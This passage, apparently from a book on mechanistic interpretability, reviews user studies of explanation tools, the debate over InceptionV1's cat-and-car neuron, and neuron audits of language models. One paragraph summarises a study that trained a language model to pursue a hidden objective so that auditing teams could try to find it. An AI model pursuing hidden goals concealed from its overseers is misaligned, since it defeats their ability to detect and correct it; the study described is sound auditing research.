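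Researchers can also test how well people diagnose problems, by planting faults in a model or its data and counting how many faults people find. This is closer to the second test, explaining why a model behaves as it does. They can also measure calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. An explanation that raises people's confidence without changing their accuracy makes them worse off, because they will now rely on answers that are no better than before.

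### Pictures of what a unit detects

Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualisation, a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding out what a unit in an image network responds to. A researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit's activation as high as possible. The resulting picture often contains something recognisable, such as fur or an eye. Supporters of the technique thought it had an advantage over photographs that strongly activate the unit. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include dogs' faces too, so they can't show which of the two the unit detects, but a synthetic picture might.

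If feature visualisations show what causes a unit to respond, they should help people predict how the unit's response will change when part of an image is hidden.

1. A participant saw nine reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.
2. The participant then saw two copies of a new photograph that strongly activates the unit. Each copy had a grey-brown square or similar patch of average colour covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible.
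3. The participant chose the copy that would still activate the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images. The two lead researchers also did the task to estimate how well highly motivated people who understood it could perform.

| Reference images | Online participants | Lead researchers |
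|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for feature visualisations.) The visualisations therefore improved accuracy by about 7 points, out of a possible 40, compared with no references, and did no better than ordinary photographs. The 60 percent baseline itself partly reflects common sense, since a simple rule that ignores the unit and chooses the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63 percent of the time.

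The experiment tested only whether people could predict the behaviour of single units. Participants didn't have to explain a mistake, change the network or predict how it would classify an image. Some of the questions may also have been nearly impossible, because a patch of fixed size can't always hide exactly what a unit responds to. People did better when the two patches had very different effects on the unit. Nearly everyone chose correctly for a few units, but scores for most units were only a little above chance. Hard questions may partly explain the low scores, but they don't explain why people did no better with visualisations than with photographs on the same questions.

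An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result. When people had to choose which of two photographs would activate a unit more, natural photographs helped them more than synthetic feature visualisations did. Researchers had assumed that the visualisations were more informative about what a unit detects, and they could not have corrected this assumption by looking at more visualisations.

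### The spike at age 38

Other studies have looked at diagnosis. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who build predictive models and are among the main users of explanation tools. The team first interviewed six of them about problems they met at work, and identified six that seemed common, such as missing values that had been filled in badly and two columns that held the same information.

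The team then built these problems into a task for 11 other data scientists. They trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using data from the 1994 US census that they had tampered with. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average. The model therefore treated being exactly 38 as a strong sign of a high income, and a chart of its predictions by age had an obvious spike.

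Each participant used one of two tools, neither of which examines the internals of a neural network. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so users can plot the effect of age or education on its own. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each of a more complicated model's predictions among the inputs.

On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 saw that data from 1994 might not suit a current model, but only four noticed the problem with the ages, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same one under different names. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant read the chart correctly, saw the spike and admitted not knowing the reason for it, but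 accepted it because the explanation "clearly shows it", and so missed the problem it revealed.

Everyone in this study had a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. Perhaps nobody would have noticed the ages without the charts.

### Explanations that made no sense

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Half saw the tools' real charts, while the other half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. If people judge a model by the content of its explanation, the second group should have noticed that something was wrong.

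People who saw the manipulated charts were clearly less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model about as ready to deploy. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported the over-trust but not the fall in confidence. This makes the result sound bleaker than it was, because participants did have doubts about the model, even though they didn't act on them.

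One reason may be that few of them knew what the charts showed, which would have made it hard to say why a number looked wrong. The researchers asked them to describe the axes. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent described the score accurately and more than half showed no understanding of it. For the other charts, fewer than 2 percent described it accurately.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. These are correlations that the team hadn't planned to test, but they suggest that some people are harder to fool than others. Even so, a participant in the same survey with four years' experience saw no red flags in the manipulated charts.

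### When a tool replaces the work

The most troubling result comes from a later experiment that did have a control group. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups and gave them the census data with two faults, the false ages and a duplicated column. One group had a normal programming notebook, two had charts from the tools in the earlier study, and two had interactive dashboards built by Microsoft and Google.

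Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, including what the model would predict for a particular person, why it had misclassified someone, and what change to a person's details would reverse a prediction. The experiment therefore covers the first two tests of understanding, prediction and explanation.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
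| Additive-model charts | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's dashboard | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

The people without a tool got about three out of five questions right, and those with one got about two. Each question had five options, two of which the researchers counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 percent, only slightly less than trained practitioners scored with a tool.

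Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart gives them one immediately. The researchers had hoped interactive dashboards would encourage people to think harder. Users did report more mental effort with the dashboards than with the charts, but they spent no longer on the questions and answered them no better. The extra effort seems to have gone into operating the dashboard, which one user called extremely burdensome to navigate.

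The size of the gap may be misleading. The researchers deliberately included wrong answers that would tempt someone who glanced at a chart, which put the groups with charts at a disadvantage. The control group used a different, though closely matched, model, and it also had access to some explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the inputs by importance, and participants could open five hints, one of which contained a chart that the other groups saw automatically. On average, they opened about three.

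The experiment compares explanations that people had to find or build with explanations they were given, rather than comparing explanations with none. The control group wrote more code and read more of the documentation, and probably learned things about the data that they couldn't have learned from any single chart. This fits the definition of substitution well, because most people who had the tools based their answers on them instead of gaining the ability that the questions were testing.

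That doesn't necessarily happen with every tool. A researcher who has to decide which activation to patch, and then works out why the patch failed, does much of the work that the control group did. A researcher whose interface displays a finished circuit with readable labels has to do much less of it.

### Experts who did no better than novices

If the problem is that people read charts carelessly, more expertise might fix it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to study a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. They identified the experts with a test of AI knowledge and an interview. They discarded a first round of recruits because many had scored well on the knowledge test but turned out to be using generative AI during the study.

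On ten questions about the model, the novices scored 81 percent on average and the experts 74 percent. The two groups were about equally confident. The study suggests that experts had no large advantage. It doesn't show that novices are better, because a gap of less than one question could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

The researchers' observations help explain why. The novices studied each chart closely and went back to it before answering. The experts skimmed the charts, formed an impression early, and preferred to test their own hypotheses with their own code. If the charts had been misleading, the experts' caution would have served them better than the novices' trust. But several experts noticed signs of problems in the data, wrongly blamed SHAP, and then used it less. Only two correctly traced the problems to the data and the model and saw that SHAP had helped reveal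 them.

As in the 2020 study of 11 data scientists, every participant had the tool, so we can't tell how much it helped either group. The experts were also young (all participants were between 21 and 30), and their expertise was in data science, not interpretability.

### Confidence before and after questions

Explanations can also affect how much people think they know. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday objects such as zippers, and Michael Chromik and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, had no technical training. The participants studied SHAP explanations of individual decisions and tried to work out how the model worked overall. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding, which suggests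 that people overrate their grasp of AI models too.

In *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* (2023), Xuan and colleagues asked people some questions they could answer from an explanation and others for which it lacked the necessary information. Rankings of how much each input matters were among the explanations people found easiest to interpret, but people often drew conclusions that these rankings couldn't support, and were overconfident about them.

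Researchers can make a diagram of their findings easier to read without helping people see what it leaves out.

An explanation can reduce people's confidence, though. Before building PatchLens, a browser tool for patching activations, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a language model. Most said they understood more about how models produce text than they had before. But some became less confident that they could explain the process, while others became more confident. Those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. One participant with a background in computer science reported understanding "a lot less" than before.

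Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a correction, because the same people made competent observations. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting. One typed a list of word pairs ("man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:") and saw "steward" ranked highly at several middle layers before the model gave a different answer. The participant saw that this might reveal a stereotype but not how to test whether it reflected a general tendency. The students could use the technique and ask good questions, but they struggled to design experiments to answer them.

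### Sixty-one people and a tool for patching

Lincroft and colleagues used the finished version of PatchLens to test mechanistic tools on laypeople in a controlled experiment. They randomly assigned 61 adults with no formal background in AI to either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. After a session of about an hour, everyone took a 13-question multiple-choice test.

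The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

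The test covered language models in general, such as why a chatbot invents court cases and whether it remembers earlier conversations, so it didn't directly measure any of the four abilities that make up understanding. Someone who can answer these questions has a rough explanation of how such models work, which is part of the second ability. But nobody had to predict the result of a new patch, the ability that practice with PatchLens should improve most. One question used the word "weights", which was taught only by the other tool. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91.

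The two groups differed most clearly in what they chose to do. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Many adapted experiments from the tutorial. After seeing a prompt which showed that the model has access only to the text it is given, one person asked it for their mother's name and added that they had told it the day before.

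This is encouraging, because people can begin to find out what a model does in new cases by writing their own prompts. But PatchLens encourages users to do this more than Transformer Explainer does. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each part of its tutorial suggests that users try their own, while Transformer Explainer starts with a working example. The result shows that a tool can get laypeople to experiment, but not that they learned more by experimenting, and their test scores give no sign that they did.

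The PatchLens group also reported slightly less mental demand (a median of 7 out of 10, against 8). They mostly complained about the controls, while the other group complained about jargon. The PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30) despite answering fewer questions correctly. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, so it's weak evidence of overconfidence.

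### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

The PatchLens study did not detect a difference in how well the two tools taught people, but this doesn't show that they taught equally well. With 61 participants, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more, so it would usually have missed a difference of one question, which would matter to a teacher.

To show that two tools are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of one question in either direction, the PatchLens study doesn't establish equivalence, because its interval runs from −2.78 to 0.34. Getting an interval narrow enough to fit would have taken about 150 participants even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, and more for a good chance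 of establishing equivalence.

The result is inconclusive, but it makes it unlikely that PatchLens taught people much more of what was on the test than Transformer Explainer did, because the interval extends only about a third of a question in PatchLens's favour. Transformer Explainer could still have taught them considerably more.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment with feature visualisations, where online participants scored 67 percent with both the visualisations and photographs. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be roughly 5 points in either direction. Someone who would make the synthetic pictures only for a gain of 10 points can reasonably treat the two as equivalent, but someone who would make them for a gain of 3 points can't.

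### From an hour's practice to years of research

Short studies of beginners are good evidence of how explanations work on people seeing them for the first time, including many who will use the results of interpretability research, such as managers, regulators and journalists. If practitioners approve a model based on a chart whose axes they can't describe, a company's board is unlikely to do better with a circuit diagram. These studies also show which mistakes people tend to make with an explanation, and specialists have to learn to avoid the same mistakes.

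Short studies give much less evidence about how far someone can get with a tool after years of practice. The researchers who worked out how a network does clock arithmetic chose their own questions, wrote their own code, and spent a long time finding out which of their ideas were wrong. A study participant given nine pictures and two covered-up photographs can do none of this.

The studies that included more experienced people don't settle the matter. In the feature-visualisation experiment, the lead researchers did only slightly better than the online participants, but they answered the same narrow questions with the same pictures. The experienced people in the other studies were data scientists, so their results don't show what a specialist in circuits or sparse autoencoders can do.

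More direct evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This was a realistic test of diagnosis because the researchers knew the tools well and could choose how to use them. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so we can't credit their whole advantage to interpretability, and four teams are too few to estimate success rates reliably.

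To isolate the contribution of interpretability, a study would give two groups of specialists the same model, the same data and several weeks, but let only one group look at the model's internals. Both groups would predict in writing how the model will behave on inputs they haven't tried, and state how confident they are in each prediction. The study would be expensive, because few such specialists exist and their time is valuable. It would also have to let them use the tools as they normally do, since the practitioners with ready-made charts did worst when the tool had completed most of the analysis before they started.

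## Do specialists' intuitions about networks hold up?

Specialists who have studied the insides of networks for years have seen thousands of neurons and many failed explanations. This experience may have given them a feel for networks that no hour-long experiment could capture, or it may mostly have made them more confident. There is little direct evidence on this question. The best available evidence is a large study of how interpretability findings spread among language researchers, and a public argument in late 2026 about whether specialists had misread a famous neuron for six years.

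### How far the findings spread

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured the influence of interpretability on natural language processing, the field that studies and builds software for human language. They defined interpretability broadly, as any work meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability, and annotated 556 papers by hand.

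A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57 percent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. The second result is approximate because a program sorted most of the papers into subfields. In two checks, it correctly distinguished interpretability papers from others 78 and 88 percent of the time. In the annotated papers, many new methods rely heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential work outside the subfield tends to cite such findings without depending on them.

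In the survey, 77 percent of respondents who worked on interpretability and 65 percent of those who worked on other things said that interpretability research changes their mental models of what language models can and can't do. This result comes closest to measuring understanding, but a mental model can change for the worse, and the team did not ask anyone to predict what a language model would do. Citations have the same limitation, since a mistaken idea can be cited thousands of times. The team also advertised the survey in its own networks, which probably attracted people who already valued interpretability research, and all but five respondents called it important.

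Most respondents thought that progress in the field would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. A less expected result is that those who worked on it, read the most of it or used its concepts most often gave it less credit than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the work better. Another possibility is that they read many average papers, while outsiders read only the famous ones. Even if the first explanation is right, it shows only that experience improves people's judgement of a literature, not their judgement of networks.

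The study shows that researchers use the findings and vocabulary of interpretability, but it doesn't show whether they understand models better as a result. A finding can be influential for years before anyone checks it closely, as may have happened with a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues described neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They presented it as a case of one neuron serving unrelated functions, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, one explanation of it that people often confuse with it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons.

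*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Each concept has its own combination of activations, and the five combinations form the corners of a pentagon. A simplified version with evenly spaced directions shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose later layers read each concept by measuring how far the two activations point in its direction. When only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1 and the reading for each neighbouring concept, 72 degrees away, is about 0.31. The right answer is easy to pick out. But suppose "dog" and "heart" are active together and "apple" lies between them. The readings are then

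$$\text{apple: } \cos 72^\circ + \cos 72^\circ \approx 0.62, \qquad \text{dog: } 1 + \cos 144^\circ \approx 0.19,$$

so the network would register an apple that isn't there. Superposition therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together. Unrelated concepts suit it well, and that would explain why cats and cars might share a neuron.

If this is how networks work, a researcher can learn almost nothing from the mixture of features a neuron responds to, because many other mixtures would have worked equally well. Researchers would have to separate the features before they could study anything, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this. *Zoom In* had also shown a circuit in which a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons, apparently storing the car feature there for later layers to recover.

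In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, took back much of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. As for the car stored among dog neurons, he now finds that nothing in later layers reads that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example.

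The V shape accounts for some cases that "cats and cars" does not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The images that don't activate it are particularly useful, because we learn little from a label that fits every image we examine.

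On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects V shapes instead of cats and cars. Both descriptions now fit the original pictures, but they differ on why those pictures belong together and which other pictures belong with them.

Head Topics reports that Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. That is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that researchers gradually get better at seeing patterns as they gain experience. The thousands of hours may have prepared him to see the V, but they hadn't prevented his earlier interpretation, and he seems to have missed the shape for years because he never asked what one thing the pictures might have in common.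 Members of the original project knew that their methods took practice. *Curve Detectors*, from the same body of work, warns that interpreting synthetic pictures of what a neuron detects "is a bit of a skill". For curve detectors, the researchers also sorted real images across different strengths of activation to check whether the neurons detected anything besides curves. That evidence doesn't depend on interpreting synthetic pictures, although someone still had to judge by eye whether each image showed a curve.

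### How one neuron could acquire several jobs

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect a closely related thing as well, then something related to that. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, in a subsection he says everyone forgot.

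Both explanations allow one neuron to have several jobs, but superposition favours combining unrelated jobs, while recursive generalisation requires each new job to be close to one the neuron already has. They also differ about smaller networks, where superposition would put more unrelated jobs on each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

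His other argument from InceptionV1 is probably stronger. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. He now judges 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, a change that added no neurons should not have fixed it. But the result depends on what he counts as easy to interpret, and he was looking for single meanings when he counted.

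Some apparent mixtures also turn out to be failures of the tools. One language model neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of the seemingly unrelated cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only earlier words. In another model, a neuron fired on "pr", on apparent gibberish in web addresses, and on some Bengali. The gibberish was encoded text, and decoding it revealed more "pr" words.

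Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something similar with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

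This supports Cammarata's general point from outside his company, since Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The point is slightly different, though, because "John" is what the neuron's outputs have in common, while the V shape is supposed to be what the inputs that activate neuron 4e:55 have in common. A neuron that adds a single word for two unrelated reasons has a simple effect but a complicated trigger, so whether it has one job depends on whether a researcher looks at its outputs or its inputs.

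Earlier work on InceptionV1 itself provides some evidence against Cammarata's intuition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders that recovered features no single neuron showed, including curve detectors for angles that were missing from the known set. These features were in the network's early layers, so he can't attribute them to the problems that made the last layer so messy. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features, but this is weak evidence against him, because an autoencoder could presumably split a V-shape neuron into cats and cars too. The paper is an early report with selected examples, but it suggests that someone who studied only neurons would miss part of what the network represents.

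### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent don't compare

News coverage of the essay focused on two percentages. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer Chinese model, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons had one main job. These figures use different measures on different models, so they don't show that researchers went from understanding almost nothing to almost everything in three years.

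| Audit | What was counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons, in a random sample of 500 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

The models differ, and so do the units counted. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. If a neuron responds to one thing at its positive end and another at its negative end, counting poles gives two clean units, while counting neurons might give one mixed unit. The tests differ even more. The 2023 project scored written explanations by how well another AI model could use them to simulate a neuron's activations, so a neuron with one clear function could still fail because its explanation was bad. In the newer audits, somebody has to decide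 whether a neuron's various activities amount to one thing, and a neuron could pass without anyone having predicted its activations.

In the middle row, at least, the model stays the same. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. With a sample that size, chance would shift the figure by only about 4 percentage points either way. The main uncertainty is over the standard for saying a neuron has one main meaning, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

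In the Qwen audit, another 7 percent or so of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata says the numbers depend on how far an auditor goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He thinks a single score is not very important and would rather ask why things share a neuron than how many do. He wanted to leave the score out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

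### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. One of his objections is that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This is difficult to settle with more examples, because both men can agree that pictures of a cat and a pool table share a corner and still disagree about whether a neuron that responds to both has a single meaning.

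Cammarata's view has some merit here. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model's concepts need not be ones people already have. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only a jumble. So a neuron may seem polysemantic only because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. But someone can always claim that a messy neuron has a single meaning nobody has thought of yet. Unless some test could show that a neuron has no such meaning, this reasoning can excuse any failure to interpret one.

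Nanda also objects that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to show that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The difficulty is real. GPT-2 XL, for instance, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs probably don't matter, but people can't identify the ones that do from a list of what each neuron means on its own.

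According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both his figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could be true, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to while knowing almost nothing about how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Hilton's figure is no easier to define than Cammarata's, since it depends on what counts as a ten-thousandth of a network's workings.

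Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata conceded much of what Nanda and Hilton were saying. He replied to his critics that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news had limits and wasn't a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. He still thinks the outlook is much better than he once believed, because understanding each neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay about his work, allows that he may be right about the breakthrough but wrong about what it means.

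In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which made "hunch" a less fair description. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Qwen model, and reports three main results.

- They switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, do most of the work.
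- A majority of neurons had a single computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team found roles by tracing which other neurons drive a neuron and which use its output.
- Short written descriptions allowed a second AI model to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the team disabled a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, this undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. The test covered only strong activations.

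These are predictions about new text, so they are much better evidence than a persuasive grid of pictures. But the tests are easier than they may seem, because even a vague description such as "geography" would separate passages about Colorado from almost any random text. Telling those passages from ones about Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues have also partly departed from the essay's main claim. They count a neuron as intelligible if it has a few describable roles, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

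How a neuron is described can also depend heavily on the text used to study it. The BERT neuron looked like a song detector in one dataset and something else in the next. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to both Goodfire publications by pointing out that people originally wanted to reverse-engineer networks to explain and predict behaviour that nobody had seen before. A neuron that does one thing in ordinary text may do another in the strange situations people worry about.

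### A test that could tell

This evidence doesn't show whether Cammarata's judgement improved. On a generous reading, he saw many examples over years of work, and better tools and a better question then let him see what they had in common. But he may just have replaced one label that felt right with another. We can't tell which from his confidence in the new label, because he and much of the field found the first one convincing too.

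The new label has better support than the old one. It covers more cases, rules some out, and comes with a theory that applies to other neurons. But someone who asks "What one thing could this be?" assumes there is one thing, and people are good at finding themes. The BERT annotators found them even in sentences selected using random directions. Someone who looks hard enough for a unifying shape may also find one in an arbitrary set of images.

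A blinded experiment could separate the two readings. It would go roughly as follows.

1. An organiser picks 100 neurons at random from a network that the participants haven't studied, and collects images that activate each one. The organiser mixes in 100 decoys. Half are random directions, and half are false neurons made by pooling the images of two neurons chosen by chance.
2. Specialists with years of experience and newcomers with a day's training write two labels for each set, without knowing which sets are decoys. One label lists what is in the images, such as "cats and cars", and the other names a single property that unites them, such as "V shapes". They also rate their confidence, and nobody can change a label afterwards.
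3. A different person, who hasn't seen the labels, chooses new images from the full range of activations. A second batch consists of images on which the two labels disagree.
4. Judges who know nothing about the network see one label and two new images, and say which image activates the neuron more. Some judges see the original images with no label, and others see nothing.

The second batch in step 3 matters most, because most ordinary images would not separate the labels. For neuron 4e:55, that batch might include the following.

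| New image | Prediction from "cats and cars" | Prediction from "V shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face from the front | Fires | Fires |
| Car from the side | Fires | Stays quiet |
| Open pair of scissors | Stays quiet | Fires |
| Round clock | Stays quiet | Stays quiet or is inhibited |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the labels. In Cammarata's revised account, the neuron detects cats and cars and also the shape they share, so its predictions for both rows are less definite. To make them more definite, he would have to say in advance how strongly a pair of scissors should activate the neuron compared with a cat.

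If the unifying labels help judges more than the lists do on images like these, the specialists have found something about the neurons. If the specialists' labels also beat the newcomers', years of practice are a plausible reason, although people who stay in the field may have had better judgement from the start. The decoys would show how often each group sees a common theme where there is none. Even if the specialists' labels for real neurons did well, it would be a bad sign if they also wrote elegant labels for pooled images and were just as confident in them.

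The experiment would need many neurons rather than many questions about a few, because answers about the same neuron tend to be right or wrong together. It would test only the first part of understanding, predicting new cases. A second round could ask the specialists to predict in writing how the network's classifications will change when someone disables a neuron. Tigges and colleagues have already used some of the methods this would require, including comparisons with random directions, but they tested AI agents' descriptions. Their results are therefore evidence about neurons, and provide little evidence about how well experienced people interpret them.

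### What a network represents and how it learned to

The argument about the V shape concerns what a neuron represents after training, while recursive generalisation is a claim about learning, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Neuron 4e:55 could detect V shapes even if networks use superposition elsewhere. Neurons could also develop in small steps and still end up with chains of associations so long that nobody could usefully name them.

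Claims about how networks learn are fairly rare in this field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from April 2026, argues that mechanistic interpretability mostly describes which mechanisms exist in trained networks and seldom explains why training forms them. The work on clock addition is a partial exception, because it linked a training rule that favours small weights to the network's shift from memorising answers to computing them by rotation. Recursive generalisation, if it holds up, would be another exception and would apply much more broadly.

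The idea that neurons gain new meanings through intermediate steps rests so far mainly on Cammarata having watched neurons grow over training and found the same pattern everywhere he looked. Researchers could test it by removing every "diy" from the training text. If "iy" leads to "do it yourself" only by way of "diy", networks trained on that text should rarely put "iy" and "do it yourself" on the same neuron. Superposition predicts that the removal would make little difference, since two unrelated things can share a neuron without anything in between. Testing one chain would prove little, because a particular neuron may not form again in a new training run. With several hundred chains and many runs, researchers could find out whether the intermediate steps matter, and they would not have to agree on what counts as a single meaning.

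## Can an explanation be verified without being understood?

Someone who doubts Cammarata's account of a neuron can check it without spending thousands of hours with the network. Verification means checking that an explanation, or a claim about a network's behaviour, is correct, and a computer can do much of this. In rough order from weakest to strongest, researchers can see whether an explanation fits known examples, use it to predict new ones, intervene in the network, compare the results with those from an untrained network, or prove a claim about the network. Wrong explanations can pass any of the first four checks, and a proof establishes only the claim that researchers chose to prove.

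### Examples, predictions and interventions

Checking an explanation against the examples that suggested it rules out very little, because the explanation nearly always fits them. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a BERT neuron changed with the dataset.

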